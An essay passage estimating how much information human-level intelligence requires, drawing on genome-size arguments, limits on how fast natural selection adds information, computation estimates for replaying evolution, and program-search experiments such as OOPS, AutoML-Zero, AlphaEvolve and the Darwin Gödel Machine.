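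### Smith's six kilobytes

Smith got a much lower figure by counting chemistry instead of letters. He treats a cell as a network of chemicals whose concentrations affect one another. Anyone who knew the equations for this network and the starting concentrations in a fertilised egg could, in principle, calculate how the whole body and brain develop. His simpler model has 23,000 proteins and 10,000 other chemicals, and each of them responds to two others on average. The description of each chemical then has three parts:

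- about 29 bits to say which two chemicals affect it
- 48 bits for eight coefficients that say how strongly it responds
- 5 bits for its starting concentration

For 33,000 chemicals, that comes to about 2.7 million bits (Smith's own total is 2.4 million). In a second model, the pieces of RNA that cells cut and splice also count as chemicals, and the total rises to 32 million bits. Smith then divides both of his totals by 50, because human and chimpanzee DNA are about 98% alike. This leaves 6 kilobytes in the first model and 81 in the second for whatever makes people intelligent, and he allows for an error of a factor of 4 either way.

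Smith also corrects an independent estimate by Eric Baum, who counted the bits needed to specify a protein by its function. A typical protein is a chain of about 300 units of 20 kinds, which takes 1,297 bits to write out. But an experiment had found that about one in 10^11 random chains of 80 units could bind to ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. If you list all such chains in a fixed random order, you need only about 37 bits to give the position of the first one that works. Multiplying by 23,341 genes, then doubling to cover regulation, gives 1.7 million bits for the whole person. Smith calls this a "rather dramatic extrapolation from one data point", and binding to ATP is probably easier than many other protein functions.

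The division by 50 is harder to accept than the chemistry, because two genomes can share 98% of their letters when more than 2% of the network matters to intelligence. Even if Smith is right about the 2%, the result is only the conditional complexity of a human given an "unintelligent" mammal that can already see, walk, remember and learn. Programmers would have to supply those abilities too, so the relevant figure is closer to Smith's undivided totals of 300 kilobytes and 4 megabytes.

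| Estimate | Size | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of the genome | 775 MB | None beyond 2 bits per letter |
| Best general compression | About 580 MB | Every letter matters |
| Dynomight, corrected | 30 to 375 MB | 2% to 25% of the DNA is enough |
| Kurzweil | 25 MB | About 6% is useful, and half of that is for the brain |
| Nielsen | 16 MB | A chimpanzee comes free, and half the difference is in the brain |
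| Smith | 6 or 81 KB | An "unintelligent" mammal comes free, and 2% of the chemistry makes the difference |

### The machine that reads the genome

Myers rejected the first step of Kurzweil's estimate, the claim that the design of the brain is in the genome. He wrote that the genome contains a collection of molecular tools, with some conditional logic that lets cells respond to their surroundings. The brain takes shape as billions of cells affect one another. "The genome is not the program; it's the data," he concluded. One of his examples was RHEB, a protein that plays a role in the brain. He estimated that Kurzweil's compression would reduce it to 12 bytes, but nobody can tell what RHEB does without knowing how it interacts with several other proteins, and biologists had to discover those interactions by experiment.

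This is the problem of the reference machine again. A genome is a program for a machine made of an egg cell, a womb and the laws of physics. *The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction* makes a similar point about genes, which can be said to code for proteins only if the surroundings are normal. By the invariance theorem, a computer program for a newborn brain needs at most

6.2 billion bits + c,

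where c is the length of a program that simulates how an embryo develops. Nobody has written that program.

If running time doesn't matter, c is probably modest. The equations that govern chemistry are short, but the simulator also needs a description of the egg. At Smith's 5 bits per chemical, the concentrations would take 20 to 260 kilobytes, and the layout of the cell and what the womb supplies would add more. The total would be small compared with the genome's 775 megabytes, but at least three times Smith's 6 kilobytes.

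The molecules in an embryo jostle one another at random, and embryos at slightly different temperatures still grow working brains. It's hard to see how a process that tolerates so much noise could depend on the hundredth digit of a physical constant. This counts against a suggestion, made by some people on internet forums, that the missing design information could be in the exact values of the constants, which might have infinitely many digits.

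Nobody knows how large c is with a realistic time limit. No computer can simulate every molecule in an embryo, so the program would need shortcuts, and Myers was right that finding them requires detailed knowledge of how proteins behave. In 2010 he listed predicting the shapes of single proteins as an unsolved first step. Software is now good at that, but not at predicting how a whole embryo develops. On the other hand, an AI could skip most of what the genome is for, since it doesn't need a liver, an immune system, or neurons that behave exactly like ours. It might therefore need much less code than the genome.

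Kurzweil replied that he had used the genome's size only to show that the brain's design can't require trillions of lines of code, and had never proposed to reverse-engineer the brain from the genome. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, answered that a seed can start a process in which later interactions add more and more information, so the size of the seed doesn't limit the complexity of the result. He compared Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in an Intel chip and says that this is all the information it takes to create Microsoft Word.

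The analogy works only if something adds information, as Microsoft's programmers do. Interactions alone don't add information in the sense of Kolmogorov complexity, because a computer that simulates a billion interacting cells by fixed rules is just running a program, like the one that prints the digits of pi. Any additional information has to come from outside the process, through randomness or the senses.

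Randomness adds information to the brain that isn't in the genome. Myers pointed out that each pyramidal neuron, a common type in the cortex, is "as unique as a snowflake", and that the genome doesn't specify the differences. Kurzweil had argued that the cortex consists of about a billion copies of one basic module. Even if the whole genome described these copies, it would have only about 6 bits for each, so most of the differences between them must come from chance and experience. A file describing one particular adult's brain would therefore be far longer than the genome. But identical twins have different random details and both grow up intelligent, which suggests that most of those details could have been different without harm. A program could generate them with a few lines that produce pseudo-random numbers.

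### What a child gets besides DNA

The senses are a more serious source of information from outside the genome. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), a neurologist's blog post about the exchange, argues that there is no such thing as a brain before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, depth perception requires practice with both eyes, and the language areas need to hear language. On this view, experience helps build the brain as well as filling it with memories.

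Smith puts visual input at 3 million bits per second, or about 1.3 × 10^15 bits by the age of 20, which is 200,000 times the genome. People retain very little of it. In Landauer's experiments, people who had never seen a passage guessed 48% of the words missing from it, while people who had already read it guessed 63%. Landauer took log₂(63/48), or about 0.4 bits, as the information they had retained per word. Allowing for forgetting, he concluded that people store about one useful bit per second over a lifetime. Smith thinks the method is crude and the true rate is nearer 5. At 1 to 5 bits per second for 16 hours a day, a 20-year-old has stored between 53 and 263 megabytes, more than Kurzweil's whole allowance for the brain.

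Most of that input can't be essential, because children born blind also grow up intelligent. Children do seem to need some rich stream of experience and other people to learn from. People had nearly the same genomes before anyone invented writing or algebra, so the genome provides the ability to learn algebra, but the algebra itself comes from teachers and books. Smith estimates that the world's libraries hold about 10^13 bits, or 1,600 times as much as the genome. A specification that requires the abilities of an educated adult therefore requires something no genome has ever produced without a culture.

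A machine could get the same upbringing, and defenders of the short program argue that the upbringing shouldn't count towards the program's length. In terms of L(S, D, T), they are right as long as D explicitly includes it. But a machine may not be able to learn from that upbringing as a child does. In Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Why AI needs a genome*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador says that people are born with neural circuits "primed and ready to learn language". A program that can't learn from ordinary conversation needs either extra code that does what those circuits do or much more data.

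The bound that survives is

L(S, D, T) ≤ 6.2 billion bits + c,

where S is the set of abilities of an ordinary adult, D is about 20 years of human experience and culture, and T is long enough to simulate the development of a person. It assumes that a computer can reproduce what a brain does. The lower figures in the table are estimates rather than bounds, because each depends on a guess about which DNA matters. The genome doesn't provide a lower limit either, because evolution had little reason to make it as short as possible. It also leaves out the cost of finding the right sequence, which took evolution billions of years.

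### One learning rule or many

The genome might contain one learning rule and a lot of instructions for building cells, or it might contain hundreds of separate mental mechanisms. A program would need to copy much less in the first case.

An experiment on ferrets supports the first possibility. As Nielsen describes it, a team led by Mriganka Sur reported in *Nature* in April 2000 that they had rerouted the signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex, which normally handles hearing. The visual cortex normally contains a regular map of orientation columns, small slabs of neurons that each respond best to stimuli with a particular orientation. The rewired auditory cortex developed a messier but clearly similar map. The ferrets also learned to respond differently to lights from different directions, so they could apparently see to some extent with their auditory cortex.

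The experiment suggests that the genome needn't contain a separate wiring plan for vision, because much of the organisation came from the input. Nielsen cautions, however, that the tests measured only very rough vision. The experiment also compared two sensory areas of the cortex, which may have been similar to begin with. It doesn't show that the same rule works for planning or language, or outside the cortex.

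Marvin Minsky thought intelligence came from a large "society" of simple but very different processes, with no single trick behind it. He pointed out that the brain has hundreds of regions with different structures, many of them involved in different mental activities. Evolutionary psychologists add that people in all cultures share many specific behaviours, such as music, dance and the use of pronouns, and some of these seem to depend on the same brain areas in everyone. Nielsen replies that different structures can still follow from common principles, just as planets and comets move very differently under the same law of gravity. He doesn't think anyone has ruled out such principles for the brain.

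Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, combines the two views. He thinks the cortex and a few connected regions learn nearly everything from scratch with a fairly simple algorithm, while the brainstem and hypothalamus contain many specific drives and reactions that evolution built in. In 2025 he argued that researchers had not yet discovered this algorithm and that large language models don't use it. If he is right, many of the built-in drives and reactions belong to the specification, because they determine what the learner finds rewarding.

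The size of the genome is consistent with either of these views. If Kurzweil's 25 megabytes were divided among 500 brain regions, each would get 50 kilobytes, which is a fair amount of code. One general rule would also fit easily in 25 megabytes.

Nielsen admits a "prejudice" in favour of a simple algorithm, mainly because optimists try more things and so discover more. Yet he doesn't believe anyone will ever find a really short program for AI, meaning one of up to a thousand lines. At Kurzweil's rate of 25 bytes per line, a thousand lines is 25 kilobytes, which falls between Smith's two estimates. Hutter's AIXItl would probably fit in that space, so Nielsen's verdict makes sense only for programs fast enough to use. He gives no calculation to support it, and his figure of 125 million bits doesn't rule out a much shorter program, since he says most of those bits might be fine-tuning.

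### A neural network with a genome

Zador calls the mismatch between the genome and the brain's wiring the genomic bottleneck. He is particularly interested in abilities that animals don't have to learn, such as spiders building webs, whales swimming soon after birth and monkeys fearing snakes. The genome must contain enough information to produce these abilities, even though it can't list the connections behind them. Simple rules such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can produce a network of any size, but the result is only a grid and can't build a web. Zador and his colleagues wanted to find out whether a small set of rules could produce a large network that already has a specific skill.

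Shuvaev and colleagues tested this with two artificial networks. The large one does the task, and the small one acts as its genome. Every neuron in the large network has a binary label. The researchers give the small network the labels of two connected neurons, and it returns the weight of their connection. They repeat this for every pair of connected neurons, so the weights of the small network are enough to generate all the weights of the large one.

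In the first test, the large network had to recognise handwritten digits. It had 784 inputs, one for each pixel, and 800 neurons in the middle, with 636,010 parameters in total. Each label had 10 bits, so the small network had 20 inputs. Training alternated between the two networks:

1. The large network trained on 10,000 images.
2. The small network trained to reproduce the large network's new weights as closely as it could.
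3. The small network then generated a complete new set of weights, and the large network started the next round with them.

After 500 rounds, the researchers measured how well the large network did with generated weights and no further training.

| Task | Compression | Score with generated weights | Score after normal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
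| Colour photographs in 10 categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

The 322-fold compression left 1,973 parameters. If each parameter takes 32 bits, the network shrank from about 2.5 megabytes to 8 kilobytes. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, the score fell to 10%, the same as guessing. The small network had therefore stored where each weight belongs as well as the typical sizes of the weights.

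The method also worked when the network had to choose actions. In BeamRider, a video game about shooting down enemy ships, the large network had 3.3 million parameters, and its initial performance stayed excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression. For a simulated cheetah that had to run forward, the researchers emphasise a compression of only 4.9-fold, though performance declined only modestly beyond that. Without compression, the cheetah often learned to tumble along on its head or slide on its back. The compressed version ran normally and adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by 50%, apparently because a small genome has little room for tricks that work in only one situation.

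These ratios are far below the factor of 160,000 between the genome and the cortex, and the tasks are much simpler than what a child does. Larger networks might compress better, because the labels lengthen very slowly as neurons are added. Ten billion neurons need labels of only 34 bits, and Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that the smallest possible genome network grows roughly in proportion to label length. Nobody has shown that a genome network near that minimum could produce anything like a cortex.

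The compression figures also leave out information that the researchers supplied. They chose the layers of the large network and wrote the code that expands the genome. They also gave each pixel a label encoding its row and column, which made it easy for the small network to use the fact that neighbouring pixels are related.

The small genome mostly stored information specific to its task. A network with the digit genome learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started with random weights. The genome for colour photographs was more useful. It helped a network learn to read house numbers as quickly as copying all the original weights did, with 92 times fewer parameters. On the photographs themselves, the compressed networks started with a higher score, but then improved at the same rate as a network that had reached that score from random weights. The genome had given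 them a skill without making them better learners. The researchers had written the learning rule, standard gradient descent, themselves.

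## How much search evolution needed

Evolution is the only search known to have produced human-level general intelligence. It kept whatever worked and added to it, which let it find far more than blind guessing could have. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. If each had been an independent random guess at a genome, 10^40 guesses would have been enough to find about 133 particular bits, or 17 bytes. Even Smith's lowest estimate of the information that makes people intelligent is 6 kilobytes.

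### How selection puts information into a genome

In a large population of creatures that reproduce by cloning and start with random genomes, about one genome in a million contains a particular combination of 20 bits. If half the offspring die in each generation, the combination's share of the population can at most double each time, even if every creature that has it survives. It therefore takes about 20 generations to spread from one in a million to the whole population, which is one bit per generation.

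Mutations can supply the parts of a combination one at a time if each part is useful separately, so the whole combination doesn't have to exist at the start. At one bit per generation, a thousand useful bits take a thousand generations, whereas blind guessing would take about 2^1000 tries.

Selection can add more information to the genome per generation when a larger share of offspring die without reproducing. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky considers parents with 16 offspring, of which 2 survive to reproduce. Selection keeps one in eight, which is 3 bits. He puts the figure for mammals at roughly 1 bit per generation, since they have fewer young and the fittest don't always survive. That bit is the total for all the genetic variants under selection in the population.

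In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, Kimura (1961) measured genetic information by how unlikely it would be to arise by chance. He showed that it accumulates in proportion to the substitutional load, the fitness a population loses while a better version of a gene replaces the old one. His value for the load, 0.199, corresponds to about 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that animals had gained around 10^8 bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian began. That is 12.5 megabytes for the whole body, half of what Kurzweil allowed for the brain alone.

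Robert Worden derived a limit in 1995 for information that shows up in an animal's body or behaviour, and he restates it in a later paper. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, and Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, both discuss how it relates to other results. In Worden's measure, a species whose members all have blue eyes has one bit more than a species in which half have blue eyes and half brown. If each pair has N offspring on average, the long-term gain is at most about

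log₂(N/2) bits per generation.

This total has to cover the immune system, the limbs and everything else, so Worden expects the brain to gain less than 1 bit per generation. The last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees lived about 6 million years ago. At 20 years per generation, that allows fewer than 300,000 bits of new brain design, or 38 kilobytes. Smith's two estimates, 6 and 81 kilobytes, are on either side of this limit, while Nielsen's 125 million bits is more than 400 times as large. Worden admits that his mathematics is not rigorous, but he expects any complications he missed to make little difference.

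### Why sex may raise the limit

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay reached a very different conclusion for species that reproduce sexually. In his model, a genome has G bits, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in each generation and the fitter half survives. If each offspring is a mutated copy of one parent, the population gains up to about 1 bit per generation. If offspring mix the genomes of two parents, it can gain on the order of √G bits per generation.

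Suppose a genome has G = 10^8 bits. Random genomes then have 50 million good bits on average, with a standard deviation of 5,000, and removing the worse half raises the average by about 4,000. If the survivors reproduce by cloning, selection can't repeat this gain for long, because the population soon descends from a few ancestors and is nearly identical. Mixing two parents' genomes restores much of the variation, so selection can produce a similar gain in the next generation.

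Worden calls it absurd to assume, as MacKay does, that fitness is a sum of the contributions of good letters, because a protein has to fold into a working shape and one broken enzyme can stop a chain of chemical reactions. He is right about parts that fail completely, but many traits depend on a large number of places in the genome, each with a small effect, as Hledík and colleagues point out. Selection can also maintain information when fitness isn't a sum. In one of their simulations, each good variant multiplied fitness by 1.01, and a population of only 40 maintained 88 bits of information spread over 1,000 places.

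Hledík and colleagues define information by comparing evolution with and without selection. If evolution under the same conditions would produce the same letters again, those letters contain information, but letters that would come out differently each time do not. They prove that the gain per generation is at most

k · N · C,

where N is the size of the population, C measures how much fitness varies within it, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction or 2 when selection acts on both parents. Kimura's and Worden's limits have no factor of N.

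The factor comes from relying mostly on chance to spread useful variants. If one individual out of N carries a useful variant, the variant has a 1/N chance of eventually spreading to everybody even without selection. Letting only the carrier reproduce would guarantee that the variant spreads, but would gain only one bit per unit of C. Weak selection only improves the odds, but it can gain up to N bits per unit of C. It gains very little for each variant, but it can act on a great many variants at once.

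With N = 10,000, k = 2 and C = 0.03, the formula allows up to 600 bits per generation. At that rate, a million generations could accumulate 6 × 10^8 bits, about a tenth of the human genome's capacity. Hledík and colleagues think that much accumulation is unlikely, because some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains.

| Source of the rate | Bits per generation | Total over 300,000 generations |
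|---|---|---|
| Kimura | 0.29 | 11 KB |
| Worden, for the brain | Less than 1 | Less than 38 KB |
| Hledík and colleagues, example | Up to 600 | Up to 22.5 MB |
| MacKay, with G = 10^8 | About 10,000 | All 12.5 MB of the model's genome |

These totals are compatible with either Smith's figure of kilobytes or Nielsen's of 16 megabytes for the difference between people and chimpanzees. The lower rates rule out Nielsen's figure only if one accepts the assumptions about selection behind them.

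### Useful partial solutions

A high limit doesn't help if there are no small improvements to find. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) illustrates this with the NK model, which biologists use to study how the effects of mutations depend on one another. A population starts with a random genome and keeps single-letter changes that raise its fitness, until every possible single-letter change would lower it.

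If each letter of the genome affects fitness independently, the population always reaches the best genome. About three quarters of the letters in a random starting genome are wrong, and selection can correct them one by one. If every letter interacts with every other, each change gives the genome an effectively random new fitness. Each improvement then makes the next one harder to find, and a genome of L letters gets stuck after about ln(3L − 1) improvements. A bacterium with 5 million letters would get stuck after about 17, with the rest of its letters still random.

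Real genomes are somewhere in between, but the example shows a problem with measuring useful DNA by how much of it selection preserves. Peck and Waxman say that at least 7% of the human genome is under purifying selection, meaning that small changes there usually reduce fitness. At 2 bits per letter, that is 49 megabytes. But in the fully interacting model, every letter ends up under purifying selection, although selection has changed only 17 of them. The 49 megabytes may therefore include a lot of accidental detail that could have started out different.

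The kind of mutation can also affect the speed of the search. In 2018, Hector Zenil, Santiago Hernández-Orozco and Narsis Kiani argued that evolution finds structure faster if mutations act on the program behind a pattern. They evolved small grids of zeros and ones toward known targets, without mixing parents' genomes. The search reached structured targets, including some small biological examples, faster when mutations with short programs were more likely than when all mutations were equally likely. The group estimated program length from the output of very small Turing machines.

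Suppose a 100-bit pattern has a 20-bit program. A random 20-bit program would produce the pattern about once in a million tries, while a random 100-bit pattern would match it about once in 10^30. Random programs have this advantage only when the target has a short program. The group also found that the bias could lead to extinctions. Their experiments don't show that DNA mutates this way, and the grids were far too small to support any conclusion about the search for a brain.

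### The computation needed to replay evolution

Shulman and Bostrom estimated what it would take to simulate all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. They started with 10^19 insects and assumed each had the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, which is probably too many. Multiplying by ten to include other animals gives 10^25 neurons alive at a time.

A simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 floating-point operations (such as additions or multiplications) per second of simulated time. An electrically realistic model needs 1.2 million, and a more detailed one needs up to 10,000 times that. More abstract models could need as little as a thousandth as many operations as the simple one. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that simulating a billion years in one year would take a computer capable of 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second. The lower end should be about 10^34 given their own inputs,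 so the total for the year would be between 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 operations.

Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate, which she called the evolution anchor, in a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive. *Revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors* (Ahuja and Schmidt) describes it as the computation done by all animals from the first neurons to modern humans. She assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time, as quoted in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022). Together they would have performed 10^25 operations per second for about a billion years, or roughly 10^41 operations in total.

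By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a language model xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Cotra's figure is 200 trillion times larger. Grok 4 had the advantage of learning from text that people had written, and its designers supplied the learning rule.

A deliberate search for intelligence could need much less computation than evolution, which didn't select specifically for intelligence. Larger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so selection often works against them. Much of the selection was for other traits, such as immune defenses against parasites and parasites' ways of evading them. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. An engineer could avoid these, give the candidates a series of gradually harder intelligence tests, and stop each test long before the end of a natural lifetime.

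Shulman and Bostrom thought such savings could amount to 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and found no good basis for choosing between them. These savings would reduce Cotra's total to 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16 operations. A computer doing 10^18 operations per second would need 30 billion years to do 10^36 operations and a hundredth of a second to do 10^16, so the estimate is a very poor guide to how much computation a well-designed search would need.

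### A world that ran the test for free

The estimates count only the operations in nervous systems. Animals also need an environment, with things to see, eat and run away from. The physical world provided this without any computation, but a search program has to simulate it, so Sempere worries that Cotra's total is too low.

A commenter on *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* replied that simple games might be enough if the AI played them for an enormously long time. A richer world also need not take up most of the computation. If a human-sized brain takes 10^15 operations per second, using the same amount again for its surroundings would be enough for nearly photorealistic graphics. The argument is weaker for Cotra's nematodes, which get only 10,000 operations per second each. Doubling the total would leave just another 10,000 for each worm's soil, food and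 neighbours.

Nobody knows how detailed a simulated world must be for intelligence to evolve in it. Shulman and Bostrom think an exact copy of nature is probably not the best place to evolve intelligence, and simulating every particle would be infeasible. Robots could evolve in the real world instead, but only in real time, so repeating important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

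### How lucky evolution was

The estimates also assume that one attempt is enough. Every evolved civilisation will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet, even if it fails almost everywhere else. Shulman and Bostrom imagine an extreme case in which only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces human-level intelligence. A replay would then need about 10^1000 planets on average to succeed.

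Luck of this kind affects the amount of search needed far more than the length of the program. Picking out one possibility in 10^1000 takes about 3,300 bits, or 415 bytes. If human intelligence depended on an accident that rare, that information would still fit in a short paragraph of text, but nobody could find it by repeating the process.

Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence against such luck. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were picked at random from all observers of some kind, such as intelligent beings. All evolved intelligent beings live where evolution succeeded, so its success here is no evidence of how hard it was. The self-indication assumption also favours theories on which more observers exist. In the extreme case, it multiplies the odds of easy evolution over hard evolution by 10^1000. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that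 some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence.

The history of other animals provides some evidence independent of this dispute. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a small wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use, and crows and elephants also developed impressive abilities on separate branches. Getting from a primitive nervous system to these abilities therefore probably didn't require extraordinary luck. Evolving a nervous system in the first place may still have required it, because all these animals inherited theirs from the same ancestor. An octopus's brain may also work in a way that couldn't develop into human-level intelligence.

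The timing of human evolution limits how many very unlikely steps it could have required. A step is hard if it would normally take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. The chance of completing n hard steps in time t is roughly proportional to t^n, so if there are many hard steps, the few planets that complete them usually do so near the end of that period. Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce humans and may have had another 1.1 billion left. With seven hard steps, about 21% of successful planets would finish that early, according to a calculation by economist Robin Hanson. With a hundred hard steps, the same formula gives about one in three billion.

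Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there was probably at most one hard step in the 6 million years since our common ancestor with chimpanzees. They caution that this reasoning can't detect certain dead ends. Most planets might quickly evolve a kind of nervous system that can never lead to human-level intelligence and that crowds out better kinds. Human-level intelligence could then be very rare, without any change in when it evolves on the planets where it does.

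## Experiments with program search and very small learners

Evolution had no programmer to help it, but it had billions of years. Researchers who search for programs by computer usually have days or weeks, so they help the search by choosing a convenient language, supplying some working code or starting with easier tasks. Each of these makes the search more likely to find the wanted program, and in some experiments one can calculate how many bits of search it saved.

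### OOPS and the Towers of Hanoi

Levin search starts from scratch on every new problem. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes a 2002 version, OOPS, that reuses earlier solutions. OOPS permanently stores each program that solves a task. On the next task, it spends half its search time on programs that begin with the latest successful one and half on new programs. Both kinds can copy stored code and change the probabilities of the instructions that come next, so the beginning of a program can redirect the search for the rest of it.

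Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of n disks on the first. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is over a billion for 30 disks. Planning programs of the time searched through sequences of moves and tended to fail beyond 15 disks. But a short recursive program can solve the puzzle for any n. It moves the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the third peg, then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it, using the same procedure for each smaller stack.

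OOPS started with 68 general instructions and three for the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, one that moves a disk and two that swap the roles of the pegs. Schmidhuber also gave it the number of disks, assigned each peg a symbol and raised the probabilities of some instructions. Even so, OOPS couldn't solve the puzzle for more than three disks in a week on a personal computer.

He then added two more instructions and gave OOPS an easier problem first, writing n ones followed by n twos for every n up to 30. For the first five values of n, OOPS kept patching the same program, which grew to about 25 instructions. At n = 6 it found a new, recursive program of only five instructions that worked for every n. That took about 0.3 days. Within another three days or so, it found a ten-instruction program that solved Hanoi for any number of disks. Its first three instructions raised the probabilities of the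 instructions in the ones-and-twos program, and the other seven solved the puzzle.

The whole run took four days and 679 billion steps. Before the practice problem, the seven essential instructions had a probability of 4.5 × 10^(−14), or about 44 bits. Afterwards, the full ten-instruction program had a probability of 9.3 × 10^(−11), or 33 bits. The practice therefore saved 11 bits, and Schmidhuber puts the speed-up at roughly 1,000-fold.

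The choice of language could have saved even more. Schmidhuber calculates that if the language had contained only the few instructions that the solution uses, the solution's probability would have been 1.2 × 10^(−6), or 20 bits, and OOPS could have found it within an hour without any practice. Knowing which instructions to delete would therefore have contributed about 25 bits, so the ten instructions are a poor measure of how much information the solution required.

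### AutoML-Zero

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, used evolutionary search to look for programs that learn, which a program for Hanoi doesn't do. Each program has three functions, which start empty. One sets up a small memory, one makes a prediction about an example, and one uses the right answer to change the memory. The search could fill them with instructions from a list of 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school. The list left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

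The search repeatedly picks ten programs at random from a population, copies the best one, makes a random change to the copy and discards the oldest program. The change can add or remove an instruction, alter an argument of an existing instruction or replace a whole function with random code.

Good programs are rare even for very simple problems. In one experiment, programs had to fit a linear formula to some data. The researchers made the search easier by fixing the program length and removing all unnecessary operations, but only about one random program in 10 million did as well as a standard method. Evolutionary search was about five times more efficient than random search on this problem, and its advantage was larger on harder ones.

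In another experiment, the program had to imitate a small neural network with random weights. When there was only one network to imitate, the search found a program that contained its weights. No fixed set of weights worked for 100 different networks, so the search instead found a 14-line program that learned the weights from examples by backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each weight contributed to an error. However, the researchers had again limited the operations to the ones needed and fixed the program's length.

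The main experiment removed these restrictions and required programs to tell two kinds of object apart in tiny photographs. It ran on 10,000 processor cores for five days. Each core tested 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second, for a total of between 9 and 43 trillion. With that many attempts, blind guessing can find a specific sequence of about 45 bits. Choosing 14 operations from a list of 58, the number available for most of the program, takes 82 bits, and specifying which parts of memory they use takes more. The search therefore could not realistically have found a program as long as the earlier one without useful partial solutions along the way.

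The best program classified 84.06% of the photographs correctly, compared with 82.22% for a hand-designed two-layer neural network and 77.65% for a simpler linear method. All three had their constants tuned, with equal computing power for the search and for the hand-designed methods. The best program added noise to its inputs and accumulated weights during training, both of which resemble techniques people had already invented.

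Real and colleagues acknowledge that their language limits what the search can find. It has no loops or function calls, so the search can only build a network with many layers one layer at a time. The language also can't express convolution, a standard way for image networks to apply the same small filter everywhere in a picture. The researchers themselves wrote the outer program that shows the examples, calls the three functions in the right order and calculates the score.

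### Searches that use a language model

A random change to a program usually breaks it. Since 2025, several well-known searches have instead used a language model to propose changes. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system from Google DeepMind. The user writes a complete starting program, which can be trivial, and a function that scores any candidate. The system then shows earlier programs and their scores to two of Google's Gemini 2.0 models and asks for improvements. It runs the edited programs, stores the promising ones and repeats.

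AlphaEvolve's most widely known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The ordinary method needs 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. The researchers also tried AlphaEvolve on over 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result for about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%.

AlphaEvolve typically needs only thousands of proposals, whereas AutoML-Zero went through trillions. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a model that has read a great deal of human code clearly makes better guesses than random mutation. AlphaEvolve also got better results with stronger language models. An evolved program of a few hundred lines is therefore short partly because a very large language model helped to find it, though the finished program can run without that model.

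People still have to define what counts as better. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that expert users spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how engineers used it to speed up encryption on Google's chips, also starting with instructions, example code and an evaluator. The search procedure is easier to copy. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

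AlphaEvolve improves whatever program the user gives it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, apply the same idea to the program that makes the changes. The starting agent was a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and one for editing files. Each new agent came about in four steps:

1. The system picked a parent from the archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
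2. A language model read the parent's test logs and proposed a new feature.
3. The parent added the feature to its own code, which produced a new agent.
4. The new agent attempted a set of programming problems, and joined the archive if it could still edit code.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must prove that a change to its own code is an improvement before making it. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice, so they test each change instead. After 80 new agents and about two weeks, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gained better editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a problem, then have a language model pick the best one.

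Selecting a parent for each of the 80 agents, and then the best agent overall, supplied at most about 400 bits (50 bytes) of information, or about one line of code. Most of the new code must therefore have come from the language model and what it learned from the test logs.

The improvements also held with another model. When the researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 19% and the evolved agent 59.5%. But the search never changed the model's weights or the procedure for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that every problem in SWE-bench Verified was solvable, but OpenAI later found in an audit that some were not. By the time of that audit, the best models were scoring 80.9%.

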